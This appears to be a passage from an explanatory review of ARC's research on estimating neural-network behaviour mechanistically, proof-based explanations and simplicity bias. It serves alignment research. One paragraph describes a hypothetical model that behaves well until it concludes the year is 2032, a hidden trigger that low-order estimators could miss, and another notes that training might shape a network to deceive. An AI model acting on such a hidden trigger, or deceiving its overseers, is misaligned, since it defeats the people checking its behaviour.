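| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
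|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, K = 1 takes about as much computation as two runs of a network with four hidden layers, and K = 2 about as much as 700 runs. They also tried *quasi-Monte Carlo* sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 1 to 10, so better-placed samples alone cannot explain the results with two hidden layers.

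The gains shrink with depth because each layer adds to the errors from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 16 when K = 4, while sampling error does not grow with depth.

In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimates worse, whereas more runs always reduce the expected error of sampling. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on one fixed network as the required accuracy increases.

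These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. They also assume that the software calculates symmetric cumulants only once, since the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is the same as that of neurons 2 and 1. The actual code repeats these calculations, and it spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. When timed on a graphics processor, the method still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but it generally performed worse relative to sampling than it did in the operation counts. According to ARC, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

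### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, where sampling is weakest. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability that this input exceeded 3. The networks again had width 256 and four hidden layers.

With K = 3, cumulant propagation used about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs. For events with probability 1/(100N), or about two in a million inputs, the typical error of sampling is ten times the probability, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation's error was under 30 per cent of the probability. It was more accurate than all the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N. For events rarer than that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

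The other methods help show where the advantage comes from. One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the value before the threshold, then assumed a Gaussian distribution. This beat ordinary sampling for these rare events but missed the distribution's lopsidedness. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples gave better results, and computing the cumulants from the weights gave the best.

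The method suits this kind of rare event because the event happens when a nearly Gaussian value lies far from its mean. Dangerous behaviour may not arise this way. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A trigger that almost never fires hardly changes the low-order cumulants of the neurons' values, so an estimator that tracks only those could miss it completely. The estimator would need advice that identifies the trigger.

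Earlier experiments with trained networks were less encouraging. Hilton and Gabriel Wu studied small language models with one to four layers and inputs of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. This event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

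Their best method for exploiting the model's internals split the activity in the model's last hidden layer into two parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 100,000 samples into ten billion artificial ones. This worked better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which used gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely.

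The experiments show that a method making modest use of a trained network's internals can perform worse than a well-designed sampling method. They do not refute the matching sampling principle, because the method itself relied on samples, analysed only the last hidden layer, and was given no advice about the model's structure. ARC responded by returning to simpler, untrained networks.

### Training on an estimate

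Ordinary training estimates the loss from samples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a dangerous event is too rare to occur in the samples, training does nothing to prevent it. Wu and colleagues hope that training on a mechanistic estimate would solve this problem, since the estimate can include events that don't appear in the samples.

Wu and colleagues tried such training on a small scale by teaching one network to imitate another, which is known as *distillation*. Both networks had four hidden layers, of width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student, and the teacher's weights were random. To estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, they treated the pair as a single larger network that receives each input twice, and applied cumulant propagation with K = 2. They compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 samples, which needed about as much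 computation per step.

After 256 steps, both students had learned to imitate the teacher to some extent, but the one trained the ordinary way did slightly better. One possible cause is that the guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while a mechanistic estimate may be wrong in the same direction each time.

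The experiment shows that one can train a network on such an estimate. It did not include a rare dangerous event, so the main hoped-for benefit remains untested.

### Other inputs and deeper networks

ARC accepts brute facts about real inputs, such as the questions people type into a chatbot, but not about networks. Its reason is that training might have shaped a network to deceive us, while nothing has shaped the world to do so.

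Knowing the network can help even when we have to learn about the inputs from examples. Suppose the inputs to a single ReLU are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and we want to estimate the average output from T examples. Averaging the T outputs gives an expected squared error of about 0.34/T. Estimating the mean of the inputs and then calculating the average output for a Gaussian with that mean reduces the error to about 0.25/T. This works because we know the form of the input distribution, which we don't for text. ARC has spent little time on such cases.

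ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd set up a public competition for deeper networks in 2026, with a $100,000 prize pool. Contestants had to estimate the average activity of the neurons in the last layer of a random ReLU network. They could use any method, including sampling.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second. If the error depends on L/n, the second phase was much easier for cumulant propagation. The ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had clearly beaten sampling. In both phases the computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs.

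One entry in the second phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined the two approaches. Its estimate was 0.75 times that of a form of covariance propagation plus 0.25 times that of an improved form of sampling. On 100 public test networks, this reduced the error score by 24.85 per cent compared with the entry's baseline. That is almost exactly what we would expect if the two methods' errors were unrelated and covariance propagation had a third of the squared error of sampling. The best weights would then be 0.75 and 0.25, and combining the methods would reduce the squared error by 25 per cent compared with covariance propagation alone.

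At this depth, at least one contestant still gained by adding samples to a calculation from the weights. This is consistent with the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method might make the samples unnecessary.

### Recurrent and trained networks

*Recurrent* networks, which apply the same weights at every step, are harder. Such a network can carry out any computation, given enough neurons and steps, so even random weights may produce interesting structure. ARC thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the full principle.

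If a network's weights have structure that would make an estimator inaccurate, that structure should also make it possible to compress the weights into a shorter description from which they can be quickly rebuilt. The advice could be this description. An estimator that works for typical random programs could then analyse the description instead of the original network, because the description would have no such structure left.

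In 2026 ARC wrote that this does not quite work as stated. For example, a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and a shorter description of the weights might not reveal it.

Trained networks pose a related problem for cumulant propagation, which assumes that the most important departures from a Gaussian distribution are the low-order ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants much more important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC suspects that the algorithm could use advice about which ones to track, and that one could update this advice after each training step. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and these updates to the much harder inductive step.

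ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. The average output can be written as an infinite sum built from tables of coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the advice can hold all the tables the estimator needs. How to compute the sum quickly enough was still unknown in 2025, except when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

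The success with random networks leaves a central part of the principle untested. Those networks needed no advice, so the experiments could not show whether short advice exists for a trained network or whether an estimator could make good use of it. Matching sampling is difficult even for very small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a recurrent network with only 432 weights that finds the second-largest number in a list, and ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on that network with a mechanistic estimate.

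## Whether neural networks lean towards simple functions

Nearly all possible output tables look like the results of coin flips. If a network with random weights were equally likely to have any of them, its behaviour would almost always look random. In experiments, many networks with random weights compute simple functions instead, but how strongly they lean towards simple functions depends on how they are built.

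### Why probable outputs are simple

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) considers any fixed rule that turns a random setting into an output. For a neural network, the setting is a choice of weights and the output is the entire output table.

Let P(x) be the probability that a random setting gives the output x. A short program can try every setting, count how often each output appears, and give each output a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. An output that comes up once in 1,024 settings gets about ten bits. The program and the code word together determine x, so

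P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and c does not depend on x. A complex output must therefore be improbable. (The program would take absurdly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.)

The constant c includes the length of the rule, which is small for a network because a few lines of code can read a list of weights and run the network on every input. Dingle and colleagues tested a long rule by feeding random inputs into a 32 × 32 grid of random 1s and −1s, which acts like one layer of a network with fixed weights. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because each output reflected the 1,024 random entries in the grid. The bound is therefore useful when we draw the weights at random, but not when we feed random inputs to a finished network.

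Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃ and assume that the bound keeps the same form:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here a and b depend on the rule but not on x. The estimate uses Lempel–Ziv compression, which scans a string and counts the new patterns. It equals this count times log₂ of the string's length. For 128 alternating zeros and ones, the patterns are 0, 1 and a long repetition of the two, so the estimate is 3 × 7 = 21 bits.

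The bound fits several systems well, including the folding of RNA molecules. But it is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can also be rare. A rule that made all outputs equally likely would satisfy it too. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether networks favour simple functions.

### Networks with seven input bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran an early test on networks with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output bit. Each function assigns an output bit to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

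The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. Every common function had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If the formula held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws are enough to measure only about ten of these, and the formula is an extrapolation over the rest.

This experiment did not show that the bias is why trained networks work, because the researchers could hardly change it with ReLU. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using tanh. A tanh network strongly favours simple functions when its random weights are small. As the weights grow, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, and the preference weakens.

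Their networks had seven input bits and ten layers of width 40. The researchers compared weight scales from 1 to 8, drawing 100 million random settings to measure the bias. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was correct, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers, and a randomly chosen one does no better than guessing on the test.

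The networks with weight scale 1 made far fewer errors than those with scale 8 on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that at scale 8 the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Even so, random weights nearly always produce a complex function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. At scale 1, the probability of each function falls roughly like 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth. Random networks are then spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, from very simple to random-looking.

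To predict the result of training, the researchers multiplied each function's probability under random weights by its probability of fitting the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits 64 random training examples with a probability of only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 per cent. This method gave a good prediction of how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

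The researchers could not calculate this for larger networks, but the same trend appeared on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Larger initial weights and more layers made the trained networks less accurate on new images.

### What training adds

Random weights almost never fit a realistic data set, so gradient descent might find solutions quite different from a typical random solution. Earlier studies disagreed about how much this matters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement.

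The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. A random walk through the possible weights, changing a few at a time, found typical solutions without gradient descent. The walk avoided levels of accuracy it had already visited often, and the amount of avoidance needed showed how many weight settings had each level. Some walks took more than 600 hours. The results for the basic network on handwritten digits were as follows.

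| Training images | Accuracy of a typical random solution | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. With 600 images, the network's design and the requirement to fit the data produce most of the improvement over guessing, even without gradient descent. But gradient descent still more than halves the errors. In all six combinations of network and data set, its advantage was smaller at 600 images than at 30, though in one of them it grew between 300 and 600.

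Training may favour simplicity in other ways. Developers often penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights by itself strongly favours functions with short programs. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training adds.

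### The role of architecture

The choice of activation function can remove the preference for simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and evaluated them on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the outputs using Lempel–Ziv compression and two metrics for how rapidly the outputs vary across the grid.

ReLU networks nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation, while multiplying internal values together raised it.

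The researchers also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. The network could be trained in the usual way but was useless in practice.

One experiment tested whether a network's initial preference matters after training. The network had to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by M, and predict whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted the scale of the values going into the activation functions.

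All three versions have almost equally short programs, so the simplicity that ReLU networks are biased towards is not the same as low Kolmogorov complexity. Similarly, parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd, have short formulas, but gradient descent has trouble learning them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that attributes this difficulty to the fact that a parity cannot be built up in steps from simpler correlations.

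How simple a transformer's outputs are also depends on its design. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 models with random weights. The sequences were fairly simple with the standard activation function, simpler with ReLU, and more complex with tanh or sine.

A preference for simplicity isn't always desirable. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of several tasks. For image classification, they found one almost identical to ReLU and its close relatives. For some other tasks, activation functions that favour greater complexity did better.

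### How correlations change from layer to layer

A theorem by Dunbar and Aaronson explains part of the difference between ReLU and tanh. It applies to wide, deep networks with random Gaussian weights, scaled so that the typical size of the neurons' values stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose we feed two different inputs to the same network. Let k be the correlation between the two values that a neuron receives, over random choices of the weights. If k = 1, the two values are always equal. In a very wide network the two values are jointly Gaussian, so they are independent if k = 0.

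The correlation in one layer determines the correlation in the next:

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function, z is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, and z₁ and z₂ are two such numbers with correlation k. To find the correlation after ten layers, we apply C ten times. A *fixed point* is a value of k that C leaves unchanged.

Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials turns C into a power series:

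C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …

None of the coefficients is negative, and they add up to 1. So C(1) = 1, which means that identical inputs always stay identical. The constant term is

c₀ = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²].

If the average of σ(z) is zero, then c₀ = 0, and zero is a fixed point of C. If σ is also nonlinear, some of the weight lies on k² or higher powers, which are smaller than k when k is between 0 and 1. C(k) is then less than k, so the correlation shrinks towards zero. Negative correlations also shrink towards zero, unless k = −1. If the average of σ(z) is not zero, C(0) is positive, so even unrelated inputs become correlated. So the outputs approach independence exactly when σ is nonlinear and has zero mean.

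For ReLU, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average square is 1/2. This gives c₀ = 1/π ≈ 0.318, and applying C repeatedly makes the correlation converge to 1. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU gives it zero mean, and the correlation then converges to 0 instead. Tanh already has zero mean because it is an odd function. For a starting correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the following values.

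| Layers | ReLU | Tanh | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Suppose the network answers yes when its final value is positive and no otherwise. After ten layers, a ReLU network gives these two inputs the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for the shifted version. Subtracting a constant changes the program very little, but it turns a function that hardly varies into one that resembles coin flips.

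The result for tanh depends on the scale of the weights. In the usual convention, Dunbar and Aaronson's scaling corresponds to a weight scale of about 1.6, which is in the chaotic regime, where Mingard and colleagues found a weaker preference for simple functions.

The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth. It also covers only a fixed set of inputs, not an entire output table. A network with 160,000 bits of weights cannot have a billion independent outputs, even if small groups of them look random. Dunbar and Aaronson based their neural-network version of ARC's conjecture on this near-independence.

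### From a simple function to a useful explanation

A low Lempel–Ziv estimate guarantees only that the table has a short description, and questions about the table can still be hard to answer from that description. For example, a logic formula with a few thousand symbols can describe a function of 1,000 input bits. But checking whether the function's average output is above zero means deciding whether at least one input makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

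Conversely, the average of a random-looking table can have a simple explanation, as with rule 30. In a tanh network without added constants, reversing the sign of every input number reverses the sign of the output. The lists of 1s and −1s of a given length therefore form pairs whose outputs cancel, so the average output over all these lists is exactly zero, whatever the weights.

Compression estimates also fail on pseudorandom tables, such as one filled with the digits of π. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that a probable output may therefore seem to violate the bound when it is actually simple. Dingle and colleagues exclude rules that mostly produce pseudorandom outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no functions that were both common and complex-looking, which they take as some evidence that their networks avoid this problem.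 But a table of 128 entries is too short for a good test, since a generator's 256-bit seed, for instance, would be longer than the table.

The problem is worse for large tables. If the outputs of our network with 30 input bits looked random enough, compression might give a complexity estimate of about a billion bits, even though 160,000 bits of weights determine the whole table.

It is also unclear which kind of simplicity these experiments measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticises the suggestion that the preference Mingard and colleagues found stands in for a universal preference for short programs. Any computable prediction method favours short descriptions under *some* measure of length. So even if networks favour functions that Lempel–Ziv compresses well, we still need to ask which data suit that preference.

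Even a strong preference for simplicity would give little protection against rare failures. Suppose a network's table of 2³⁰ outputs follows a simple rule, and we change one entry. Describing the new table takes only about 30 extra bits, to identify the changed entry. If a table's probability were exactly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits, each table with one exception would be about a billion times less likely than the original. But there are about a billion such tables, so together they would be roughly as likely as the original.

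## How compact the explanations found for trained networks are

Even if a network computes a simple function, researchers still have to work out how. They have tried to do this for a few small trained networks, and score the resulting explanations in two ways.

One way to measure how compact an explanation is is to turn it into a proof. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that its accuracy is at least some number b without running it on every input. Two extreme proofs require no understanding: running every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes longest, and stating that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which takes no work. Between these extremes, a better explanation gives a higher b for the same work, or the same b for less. Researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute b, because anyone checking the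 proof has to repeat them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a test for explanations found by any method, since an explanation must be both accurate and simple to do well on it.

### Surprise accounting

The other way comes from ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It applies to heuristic arguments as well as proofs, and it measures everything in bits:

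total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. For example, noticing that a gate is an OR when it could equally have been an AND adds 1 bit. The second term measures how improbable the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits that returns TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight bits through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates in various places, and a final gate joins the halves.

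| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is TRUE with probability 1/2, so a TRUE output carries 1 bit of surprise per input. An OR of two random bits is TRUE with probability 3/4, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per input.

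Comparing the NOT gates at 15 pairs of corresponding places takes 15 more bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, but the probability of TRUE rises only to 0.78125, so the total hardly changes. The benefit comes from the next step, which uses 7 bits to compare the seven pairs of gates and shows that one half is exactly the negation of the other. One of the halves is therefore TRUE on every input, so their OR is always TRUE.

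ARC had made the circuit by choosing one half at random, adding a negated copy and joining the two with an OR. This construction fixes 23 binary choices (15 for the NOT gates, seven for the other gates and one for the final OR). The total surprise of the last explanation is also 23, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

ARC calls an explanation of a trained network a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. This number is at most the size of the weights in bits. If a network has memorised facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, a list of those facts is good enough.

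### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the first method on networks that return the largest of K numbers. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms inside trained networks.) They mostly used lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and there are about 16.8 million such lists. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with 8,320 weights, from different random starting points. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

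These networks use *attention*, a calculation that gives each number in the list a share of influence on the output, with the shares adding up to 1. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others, so the largest number usually gets most of the influence. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares, and the largest one gets the highest score.

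Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the range.

| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three distinct numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use the cheapest limits on small leftover terms | about 2²¹ | 28.3% |

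The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average, so a list of four different numbers behaves like a mixture of simpler lists. If the network is right on all the related lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must be right on the original list too. This proof is about four million times shorter than the proof that runs every list, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

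The shorter proofs use the fact that a number's share of the attention depends almost entirely on its size. The network's attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with one score for each combination of a number and the last number in the list. One simple pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so a list of 64 scores can nearly replace the whole table. In networks where the main pattern was stronger relative to the others, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds. This supports the idea that a more accurate explanation makes a better proof.

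These proofs are compact only compared with running every input. The one that guarantees 95.3 per cent still takes about 4,000 operations for each of the network's weights. Its guarantee is also much less precise than an estimate from sampling. Testing 10,000 random lists would give the accuracy with a typical error of 0.03 percentage points, although it would not prove anything.

### Structureless noise

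Short proofs give weak bounds largely because of what Gross and colleagues call *structureless noise*. The weights contain many small components with no visible role in finding the largest number, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

Suppose 100 components each change a score by 0.01, up or down. In the worst case, all the changes are in the same direction and the score changes by 1. If their directions are independent, the typical change is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. With a million components, the worst case is a thousand times the typical one.

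Multiplying matrices makes the problem worse. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, leaving four that look like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these four adds an error to the scores that differs by at most 1.85 between any two numbers in the same row of the table. This is small, because increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. But they had to multiply out all four matrices to find the 1.85 figure, which is the work a shorter proof is meant to avoid, and methods that take less computation give only upper limits on it.

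| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest factors by which each can stretch a vector | about 43 |
| Bound them one after another, in time proportional to the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

If the error were as large as the last limit, noise could outweigh a gap of almost 400 between two numbers, even though no number is above 63. The overall sizes of the matrices (the square roots of the sums of their squared entries) are roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10. These sizes multiply to 1,932, but the product of the matrices has an overall size of about 12. That size could reach 1,932 only if each matrix magnified exactly what the others produced, which rarely happens with matrices that resemble noise.

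Gross and colleagues also replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random numbers from the same distribution. The largest difference was then about 1.31, which is closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the proved limits. But the true value is about four standard deviations above 1.31, so the leftovers are not purely random. The errors tend to be greater for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training does not remove this pattern because a large maximum is usually further from the next-largest number.

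ARC suspects that many networks have no short description of why small errors fail to build up. If an explanation had to be a proof, this would support the pessimistic view that these networks have no compact explanation. ARC instead sees it as a reason to use heuristic arguments, which may treat the errors as independent until someone points out a relation between them. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

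Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to a similar network that finds the largest number in a list of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ such lists, too many to run the network on all of them. Wu's method divides the distribution of each internal value into ten equally likely parts, stores the average of each part, and combines values as if they were independent. It estimated that the network assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure is 0.99990.

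The method was less accurate on 100 versions of the network to which Wu had added random noise. Its estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and sampling achieves a typical error of that size with at most 400 runs. Wu strongly suspects that the explanation contains more surprise than ARC's standard for a full understanding allows.

### A hidden layer that estimates an area

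The networks Gross and colleagues studied had no hidden layer of ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains such a layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more. The layer has 512 neurons and about 131,000 weights.

Earlier researchers had found that these networks represent numbers as angles. A number a becomes the angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59, so adding 59 to a leaves the angle unchanged. But the researchers could describe what the hidden layer did with the angles only by running it on every input.

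Yip and colleagues describe each neuron by a single angle φ. Apart from a factor that all neurons with the same k share, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)). It then adds this value, multiplied by cos(kc + 2φ), to the score of each possible answer c. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

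∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ goes once round the circle. The cosine on the right is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The main network Yip and colleagues studied uses four values of k, for which the rectangles miss the exact area by 3 to 5 per cent on average. Using a calculation that takes time proportional to the number of weights, they could prove only that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent. Any limit below 100 per cent shows the explanation has captured something, but these limits are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the researchers know of no efficient way to calculate how far the resulting errors cancel.

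The explanation fits many of the 151 trained networks, but not all. It requires every neuron to use the same k for its input and its output, which was true in 100 of them. Those 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and k. The measured errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of these combinations, and the median proved limit for those 295 was 40 per cent.

The neurons share the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, so the right answer barely stands out for those pairs. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main k, and Yip and colleagues show that this weak response raises the right answer's score for just these pairs. A heuristic estimate that treated the weak response as independent noise would miss this effect.

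Modular addition is an example of a *group operation*. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that other researchers studied networks trained on more general group operations and found that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound at the same proof length.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for modular addition, whose neurons follow exact cosine or square waves, almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows without limit. The proof explains why the algorithm works, but it doesn't show how closely a trained network follows it.

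### The position of the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for networks small enough to explain completely. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of Gaussian random numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Fully understood? |
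|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the point (x₀, x₁) lies in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, perfect accuracy requires equal coefficients, but they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge next to the line x₀ = x₁, which contains about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured error rate.

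ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for their near equality in the other two. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left in the behaviour. Training probably had to use about that many bits to make the coefficients so nearly equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimate also takes just a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

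This method checks the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between the weights. The resulting estimate roughly matches sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to a full understanding.

ARC understands only part of how the 432-weight network works. Five of its 16 neurons approximately track the largest number so far and what the largest would be without one of the last three numbers. These *leave-one-out maxima* are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99 per cent accurate.

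The handmade network does not explain the trained one, though. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade version. ARC also has not explained how the approximation errors build up. It therefore could not use its partial understanding to estimate the 95.3 per cent accuracy well.

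### Checked explanations of language models

The studies of addition and of finding the largest number used proofs written by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's activity in many layers at once using a shared list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper's main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

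The proof limits the error one layer at a time. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

If K = 10, an error could grow by a factor of 10,000 over four layers. In practice the method gives a meaningful bound for a single hidden layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a typical crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for, on average, 30 per cent of the features' combined effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the model's activity almost as well. The penalty reduces this source of error, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for the whole model.

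Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked a weaker property. Researchers often study a language model through simpler *replacement networks*, each trained to imitate part of it. Ladner and Althoff computed guaranteed limits on how far a replacement can differ from the original when words in a given sentence are swapped for synonyms.

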